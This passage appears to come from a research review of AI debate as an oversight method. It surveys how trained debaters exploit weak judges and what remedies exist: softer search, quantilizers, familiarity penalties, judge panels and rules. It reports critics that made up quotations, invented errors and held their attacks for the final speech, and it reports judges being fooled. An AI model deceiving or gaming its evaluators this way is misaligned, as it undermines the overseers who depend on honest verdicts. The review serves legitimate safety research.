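Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The lone proposer exploited this judge sooner than the stronger one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped more. With that rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge, where a rebuttal had made no difference.

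When the critic spoke last before the weak judge, it mostly bluffed, making up quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer spoke last, its rebuttals became aggressive too, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, so the proposer's extra speech improved the verdicts.

In another test, the critic was instructed to lead the weak judge to the wrong conclusion. It invented errors throughout training, which made the verdicts worse. Yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as against an ordinary critic.

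### How worse verdicts can train a better proposer

Wells and colleagues (2026) found the same combination without telling any debater to mislead. They trained debaters from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on hard problems from the MATH dataset, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of their debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke last.

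After about 50 rounds of training, the judge's verdicts in this version became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it only in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The proposer's solutions still kept improving, and their accuracy ended up between that of a lone proposer and that of one trained on true answers.

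Both results can hold because the proposer learns from differences in reward between its solutions. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a correct solution, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the proposer is right with probability p, its expected reward is

p · a + (1 − p) · b = b + p · (a − b).

The incentive to be right more often is therefore a − b. Wells and colleagues had the proposer attempt each problem eight times and subtracted the average reward from each attempt's reward. An attack that lowers all eight rewards by the same amount then has no effect on what the proposer learns.

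The table shows an invented example in which 80% of the solutions are correct.

| Situation | Judge accepts correct solutions | Judge accepts wrong solutions | Accuracy of verdicts | Incentive to be right (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 82% | 40 points |
| Critic exploits the judge | 30% | 5% | 43% | 25 points |
| Lone proposer exploits the judge | 98% | 95% | 79% | 3 points |

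When the critic exploits the judge, most verdicts are wrong, but a correct solution still has a clear advantage over a wrong one. When a lone proposer exploits the judge, 79% of verdicts are right, but almost entirely because most solutions are correct, and the proposer gains hardly anything by solving the problem.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* measures this loss of incentive in a small Qwen model trained on its own verdicts on GSM8K. The model had little room to reason, which kept its accuracy near 20% throughout training, but its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, and a − b fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Approval didn't become inflated in a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not the training method.

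A critic can also destroy the incentive to be correct if it wins too often, because a − b can't be larger than a. If 80% of solutions are correct but the critic wins 98% of debates, the judge accepts at most 2.5% of correct solutions, so being correct raises a solution's chance of acceptance by at most 2.5 percentage points. This may explain the collapse in accuracy that Kenton and colleagues report in early runs without a word limit on the critic.

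An accurate proposer is enough if, like Kenton and colleagues, we plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. But a judge that rejects 70% of correct answers is little help if we want to use the debate itself to check an answer.

The evidence from Wells and colleagues is also preliminary. The main results come from one random seed, and the team had worked more on the debate prompts than on the lone proposer's. When a copy of the original Qwen model replaced Llama as the debate judge, the rejection of correct solutions grew more slowly, and debate no longer had a clear advantage over the lone proposer. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered the problems before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning.

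### What the last word adds

Speaking last can help a critic get correct solutions rejected or a proposer get wrong ones accepted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that accepting wrong solutions is worse for training because it reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting correct ones only withholds a reward. Letting the critic speak last is therefore safer for training, as long as the critic doesn't win nearly every debate.

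The critic has another advantage that a final rebuttal wouldn't remove. Kenton and colleagues note that the critic sees the solution before writing, so it can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack the critic chooses.

### Better judges are harder to fool

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested how the damage depends on the judge. Wang trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to win approval for their GSM8K solutions, using 12 pairings of a model with a frozen judge. There was no opponent. For each pairing, Wang calculated the fooled fraction

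h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts and FPR₀ is that share before training. It is 0 if training changes nothing and 1 if the judge ends up accepting every wrong solution.

After 100 to 150 rounds, h ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. It was usually lower for judges that were better at scoring a correct solution above a wrong one before training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, h was lower for the larger judge. But size alone is a poor guide, because among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, h was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

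None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. With a small OLMo judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge's approval rate rose from 62% to 100%. Wang also tried rewarding correct answers, which raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but made no clear difference to the smaller one. The judge therefore can't explain the smaller model's failure to improve.

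In two planned comparisons, Wang found that judges with a larger lead in ability over the model in training did not hold out longer against exploitation. This is evidence against explaining the speed of exploitation by the gap in ability. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead was half fooled after about 26 rounds, compared with 90 for the other judge. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of its lead. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model, so the experiment provides little evidence about weak judges overseeing much stronger debaters.

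The wrong solutions that fooled these judges were ordinary, fluent and confident, with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic. One did every step correctly until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A model makes mistakes like this without any training against the judge, so best-of-N selection can find them too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that approval and accuracy also diverged under best-of-N in programming and competition mathematics. But an elaborate habit such as impersonating the judge may be too rare in a model's ordinary writing for a small search to find.

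It is less clear how widely judges share these weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, training against a Qwen judge also raised the share of wrong answers that other judges accepted, from 76% to 92% for Gemma and from 48% to 57% for Llama. Wang found that solutions that fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled the larger Qwen judges sometimes did. Perhaps a weak judge makes many errors that other models don't, while the errors that remain in a better judge are ones that other models make too.

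### A critic that knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used no search or training, so it shows how judges respond to critics that have not learned to exploit them. It scored judges by macro-F1, which averages their performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same verdict. On this measure, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in the three pairings where it helped.

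In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions, and with its help the judge came within 3 points of the critic's score. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough. The paper treats this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings and the successful ones also used the most capable models.

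In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, but the judge still checked less for itself when it had a critic. For one of these judges, the share of its correct verdicts that it had worked out itself fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. A judge that repeats the critic's claims without checking them will repeat false ones too, so search could exploit this error.

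These critics had no particular reason to exploit it, since they were free to agree with the proposer. Most of their mistakes were endorsements of wrong solutions. The trained critics in the experiments by Wells and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues earned rewards only by attacking, and their mistakes were mostly invented objections. A critic's errors before optimization are therefore a poor guide to its errors afterwards.

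A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may also be unable to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train one critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it became accurate. They rewarded another for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking or defending the solution, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy.

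### Biases in human judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested human weaknesses that a debater might find. Each of 369 participants read a debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a bias. The four styles relied on anchoring (giving too much weight to early information), logical fallacies, jargon and length.

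These styles raised a side's chance of winning by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues gave the styles to the true and false sides equally often, so the average gain went to whichever side used them, whether or not it was right. If both debaters learned the same style and gained equally from it, the advantage might cancel out.

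The debaters used these styles because their instructions told them to, and the study doesn't show that training would produce them. But Liu and colleagues had six language models judge each manipulated debate, and they regenerated the debate until at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. This selection was in effect a small search against model judges, and they then tested the results on people. They didn't compare the selected debates with unselected ones, so we can't tell how much the selection contributed.

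Human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, even though the second speaker had the last word. Human judges may favor the first speaker. But the difference could also come from the stories, because there were only four, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

### Beliefs the judge already holds

Carro and colleagues tested a different source of recurring error, the judge's existing beliefs. They told some AI judges to hold a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed, and then had them judge a debate about a more specific claim on the same topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under a false belief fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while its accuracy under a true belief rose from 91% to 93%. Debate therefore moved this judge slightly further towards what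 it already believed. Debate corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro more often, raising its accuracy under a false belief from 3.5% to 20%.

One false belief can affect a judge's verdict on many questions, so a debater that discovered it could reuse the same line of argument. The debaters in this study couldn't do this because they argued for assigned claims without search or training, and nobody told them what the judge believed. The 16-point improvement among human judges came from debates under the same conditions, so we don't know how those judges would have done against a debater that had practiced on people like them.

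## Ways to limit the harm and what they cost

Searching less is the remedy for judge exploitation that takes the least computation. In the earlier example, an argument whose judge score is at percentile u has an average true quality of u − 0.75u². Quality peaked at 0.30 with three or four drafts and fell back to 0.25 with unlimited search. A limit of three drafts would have kept the gain and saved nearly all the computing time, but whoever sets the limit has to know where quality peaks.

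### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N keeps the large pool of drafts but doesn't always play the top one. The debater writes N arguments and plays argument i with probability proportional to

exp(λ · sᵢ),

where sᵢ is its judge score and λ controls how much the score counts. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative called best-of-Poisson. The debater writes a random number of drafts, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and submits the one the judge scores highest. For any given average judge score, the ideal selection rule is the one that strays least from the debater's ordinary arguments, as measured by KL divergence. Nobody can compute that rule exactly for a language model. When scores are converted to percentiles, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 of the ideal rule's,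 and μ is the only setting to tune.

Khalaf and colleagues tune all these methods with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which looks for the hacking threshold. For best-of-N it works like this:

1. Collect a sample of arguments, each with a judge score and a true score.
2. Replace each judge score with its percentile u in the sample.
3. For a trial value of N, multiply each true score by (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1), which shows whether a slightly larger N would play that argument more or less often, and add up the results.
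4. If the total is positive, try a larger N. If it is negative, try a smaller one. Stop where it reaches zero and round to a whole number.

The true scores are needed because two judges could give exactly the same spread of scores but have different thresholds. Khalaf and colleagues describe the labeling as a one-time calibration, for which a stronger and more expensive model could supply the true scores. The sample may still need to be large, because with N = 100, 63% of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, and 1,000 labeled arguments include only ten in that range.

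In one experiment, the proxy was deliberately corrupted to be wrong about only the top 5% of answers. Soft best-of-N with a tuned λ still produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 samples. With proxies trained on noisy preference labels, tuned soft selection reached the peak in true reward without the later fall.

Softening mainly reduces the harm from a large search, and a small search may do just as well. In the example above, a debater with an enormous pool of drafts does best with λ at about 5, which gives an average quality of 0.294. That is much better than always taking the top-scoring draft, but best-of-3 gives 0.30 with a tiny fraction of the work.

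Another option is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of the options. Picking from the top half in the same example gives 0.3125. Quantilizers also guarantee a limit on how often a debater plays any argument, as *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* explains. For example, a debater that picks at random from the top tenth of its ordinary arguments can't play any argument more than ten times as often as it would without search. If one ordinary argument in a thousand contains a winning trick, this debater plays a trick at most 1% of the time, compared with 63% under best-of-1,000.

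### Penalizing unfamiliar arguments

A quantilizer is equally wary of every high score. Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unusual answers in particular, because a reward model is more likely to misjudge answers unlike those it learned from. Their method, which they call caution, picks the answer x with the highest

s(x) − λ · ‖P(x) − T(x)‖².

Here s(x) is the reward model's score and T(x) is its internal representation of the answer, read from one of its layers. P(x) is a second, smaller network's prediction of that representation. Yu and colleagues trained P on ordinary answers from the same language model, without labels marking which were correct. It learned to predict familiar answers well and unusual ones badly, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is.

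P was trained only on GSM8K problems, then tested on those and on two harder sets. The table shows accuracy when selecting from 512 answers.

| Problems | Reward score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty also raised the peak accuracy, from 79.3% to 82.6%. On the harder sets, the best results came from ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar answer. This is stronger evidence that the score had become misleading than that familiar answers tend to be correct.

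The theoretical support for caution comes from a simplified setting in which answers are independent random vectors and true quality is a linear function of them. Under fairly strong conditions, caution's advantage over best-of-N grows at least as fast as √log N, and the gap in quality between its answer and the best available one becomes negligible relative to the quality of the best. The penalty adds a modest amount of computation, about as much as the score itself takes.

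In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The problem was to find the difference between the amounts of laundry Raymond and David do. Sarah does 400 pounds, which is four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, so the difference is 100 pounds. The wrong answer, which was long and neatly numbered, halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50. Yu and colleagues think it looked unfamiliar because it ignored the required format.

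The main risk is that the penalty can reject a true argument because it is unusual. Suppose Alice has a decisive proof that scores 2 standard deviations above average and is 1 standard deviation more unfamiliar than average. She also has a routine argument that scores 1 standard deviation above average and is of average familiarity. If the selection rule gives 80% of the weight to the score and 20% to the penalty, the proof wins by 1.4 to 0.8. If it gives 40% to the score and 60% to the penalty, the routine argument wins by 0.4 to 0.2. On GSM8K, the best results came from giving the penalty 60% to 80% of the weight.

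The penalty would also miss falsehoods that look ordinary. The wrong solutions that fooled Wang's judges were fluent and conventional but contained an arithmetic slip. P is also a learned model, so a debater that knows about the penalty can search for false arguments that look familiar. Yu and colleagues didn't test the method against such a debater.

### Lookahead that tracks its own errors

*Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) proposes a remedy for lookahead pathology. At each position, the search makes a direct forecast and computes a value from the positions below. It then estimates how likely each result is to be wrong and keeps the more reliable one.

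Suppose Alice has two possible openings, Bob has two replies to each, and every forecast of the winner has a 10% chance of being wrong. After the first opening, both of Bob's replies look like wins for Alice. As in the earlier calculation, the searched result has a 19% chance of error. A direct forecast of the same position also favors Alice and has a 10% chance of error, so the search uses the direct forecast instead. After the second opening, only one of Bob's replies looks like a win for him. The searched result has a 9% chance of error, so the search keeps it.

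Alice's position therefore looks like a win because of the first opening. This is wrong if both openings actually lose, which has an estimated chance of 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1%. Ordinary minimax would have used 19% instead of 10%, giving 17.3%.

Wilson and colleagues tested error-minimizing search on 10,000 of Pearl's board-splitting games, using artificial forecasts that were wrong 10% of the time. It was the only one of three methods that didn't get worse as it searched deeper. When the forecasts came from counting squares, it still clearly beat minimax but did slightly worse than an older method that multiplies probabilities instead of taking maxima and minima.

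The main drawback of error-minimizing search is that it can't look as far ahead as minimax in the same time. It has to examine the whole tree, while minimax programs normally skip branches that can't affect the choice, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. The lost depth is a serious disadvantage in games without pathology. Error-minimizing search also assumes that forecast errors are independent, which is doubtful in a debate, and that their frequency is known. A debater could estimate the frequency by comparing old forecasts with verdicts.

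This method addresses forecast error only, so it would help Bob defend Venus as readily as it would help Alice defend Mercury.

### Adding noise to the feedback

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated games with a very large number of possible moves, K, such as games where the moves are sentences. It measures regret, which is how much less a player earns than the best single move in hindsight would have earned. If a player can only look up the exact best reply to its opponent's past moves, no efficient method can in general avoid a regret of around √K. If the player adds random noise to the payoffs before looking for the best reply, its regret over T rounds is about √(T · ln K). With a million moves, √K is 1,000 and √(ln K) is about 3.7.

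Chen and colleagues then tested noise in debates about hidden stories, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. The judge reported its probabilities after each of up to five rounds. In one version, each debater saw those probabilities with separate random noise added, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In another, the debaters chose their words more randomly, and a third version did both. All three led to more correct verdicts than the control on 100 questions, but only the combined version's improvement was statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.045), and it wouldn't be after a standard correction for testing three versions. Part of the improvement came from the judge abstaining less often.

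The theorem applies only loosely to the experiment. It is about a player's earnings over many rounds, whereas these debates had at most five rounds and the outcome of interest was the truth. The debaters also didn't compare several drafts, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise protects a judge from search. Noise can also hurt the honest side, which may abandon a good line of argument because of a misleading score.

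### More judges

Suppose each judge's error has variance e, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of the average of k judges then has variance

e · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

The second term shrinks towards zero as k grows. The first doesn't depend on k, because averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share.

The earlier example can show how this affects search. There, argument quality has an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 6, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 8. The debater plays whichever of 16 arguments has the highest average score from the panel.

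| Judges | Error left, independent errors | Error left, ρ = 0.5 | Winner's quality, independent errors | Winner's quality, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 60.5 | 57.7 |

With correlated errors, a hundred judges are worse than four independent ones.

A panel of k judges with an average correlation of ρ is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, so the panel was worth 2.18 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had a correlation of 0.206 and were worth 3.51. However many judges we add, the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2.6 for the first panel and 4.9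 for the second.

Choosing different models helps less than we might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that shared errors remained when the model family, prompt style or training seed changed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one judging model was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer in 82 of those cases.

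Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges in debates. They gave some judges on each panel a true general belief about the topic and the others a false one, with one group larger by a single judge. The true and false beliefs were in the majority equally often, so a panel that simply followed its majority would be right about half the time. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed five models.

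| How the panel decided | Models | Accuracy with 3 judges | Accuracy with 7 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Same | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | Same | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion, then individual answers | Same | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion, then individual answers | Mixed | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Discussion until consensus | Same | 44.0% | Not tested |

None of the differences between three and seven judges was statistically significant. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels by 6 points but slightly lowered that of identical ones. In discussions among three copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In mixed panels these figures were roughly reversed. However, the mixed judges also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come from using different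 models. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting among mixed judges.

Human judges did better. Their accuracy under majority voting rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and under weighted voting from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate brought no further improvement. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained.

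The experiment was partly a response to *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026). According to Carro and colleagues, that paper shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues theoretically that diverse juries could reduce the risk. It also predicts that a bigger jury won't help if its members share a bias, which fits the results for identical judges. But Voudouris and colleagues are most concerned about the worst claims a debater could get past a jury, and the debaters in this experiment argued for assigned claims instead of searching for such claims.

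Search can defeat even a panel of judges with independent errors. Suppose each of three judges is fooled by a tenth of Bob's drafts, and he needs two votes. Then 2.8% of his drafts will fool the panel. If he can consult the judges while he searches, he has a 37% chance of finding a draft that fools the panel among 16, compared with 81% against a single judge. With 100 drafts, his chance against the panel is 94%. In this example, the panel takes three times as much computation as a single judge, and Bob needs about three and a half times as many drafts to fool it.

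### Rules about what debaters can say

Word limits stop a debater from winning by sheer length, as the critic did in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, but they put arguments that need more space at a disadvantage. If Alice needs 400 words to prove her answer and Bob can state a plausible error in 50, a limit of 100 words favors Bob. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) instead lets the judge request any number of rounds but deducts 0.05 points for each one, which gives the judge a reason to stop when another round is unlikely to help much. Some rounds may also be unnecessary. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that removing the rebuttals from debates about code and logic made essentially no difference to the judge's performance.

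Requiring evidence that the judge can check limits how much a debater can make up. The story debates did this by marking exact quotations. Kenton and colleagues did something similar for mathematics by telling the judge to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it in full, because the proposer might cite results that don't exist. This rule also rejects correct solutions that cite a real advanced theorem without proving it, so a proposer may have to avoid the shortest valid proof. In the story debates, some true answers are implied by the whole story but not stated in any single passage, so a debater can't establish them with a single quotation.

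Concrete evidence may help human judges. When Liu and colleagues asked people to explain their verdicts on the detective stories, those who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate. The sample was small, and some of the stories were easier than others.

Making debaters commit to one claim helped the honest player in the 2018 digit game, but a poorly designed version of the rule can remove the incentive to reveal useful evidence. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, one rule let the opponent commit to the same digit as the advocate before either revealed any cells. Once they agreed, neither could gain by revealing informative cells. With judges that learned from these debates but couldn't see the claims, the advocate named the right digit 94% of the time, while the judge was right only 58% of the time, slightly worse than with random cells. When the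 opponent committed after all the cells were visible, the judge's accuracy rose to 88%, though the advocate's fell to the same level. If the judge could see the claims, accuracy was about 94% under both rules.

A commitment rule, which makes every critic defend an alternative, also excludes valid objections from critics that don't have the right answer. A reviewer can show that a program crashes without being able to write a working one.

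### Who would adopt each remedy

A debater rewarded for the verdict will adopt whatever helps it win, which excludes most of the remedies that would protect the judge.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Main cost | Would a debater adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller or softer search | Verdict error | True labels for tuning | No |
| Penalty for unfamiliar arguments | Verdict error on unusual arguments | Loses unusual true arguments | Only if the verdict includes it |
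| Error-minimizing lookahead | Forecast error | Less depth | Yes, where lookahead hurts it |
| Noisy feedback | Overreaction to past moves | Misleads honest debaters too | Only if it wins more |
| Several judges | Independent verdict errors | More judging | Has no say |
| Limits on length, evidence and claims | Verdict errors that depend on what the rule forbids | Excludes some true arguments | Only if breaking the rule loses |

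A developer that runs both debaters can directly limit how much they search, but the limit must apply to both, or the unrestricted debater gains an advantage. Limiting the number of samples may not be enough, because a model that reasons before it writes can compare several arguments privately and submit only one. The developer would therefore have to limit reasoning as well, which may also make a debater miss the decisive true argument.

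The alternative is to change what the verdict rewards, for instance by subtracting the unfamiliarity penalty from the judge's score, so that a debater has to take the penalty into account to win. Awarding the win at random, with a probability that rises with the score, doesn't have this effect, because the highest-scoring argument still has the best chance of winning and the debater will still use it.

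A ceiling on the score does remove the reason to keep searching. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a lone advocate gets full marks for any argument that scores above the median of its ordinary drafts. It can stop at the first draft that passes, which takes two attempts on average. The average quality is then 0.3125, the same as for the quantilizer and higher than best-of-N achieves with any number of drafts. Choosing the right ceiling requires true labels, just as choosing N does. In a debate, a ceiling also produces ties, because two debaters who search long enough will both get full marks. The judge's scores then can't distinguish the true answer from the false one.
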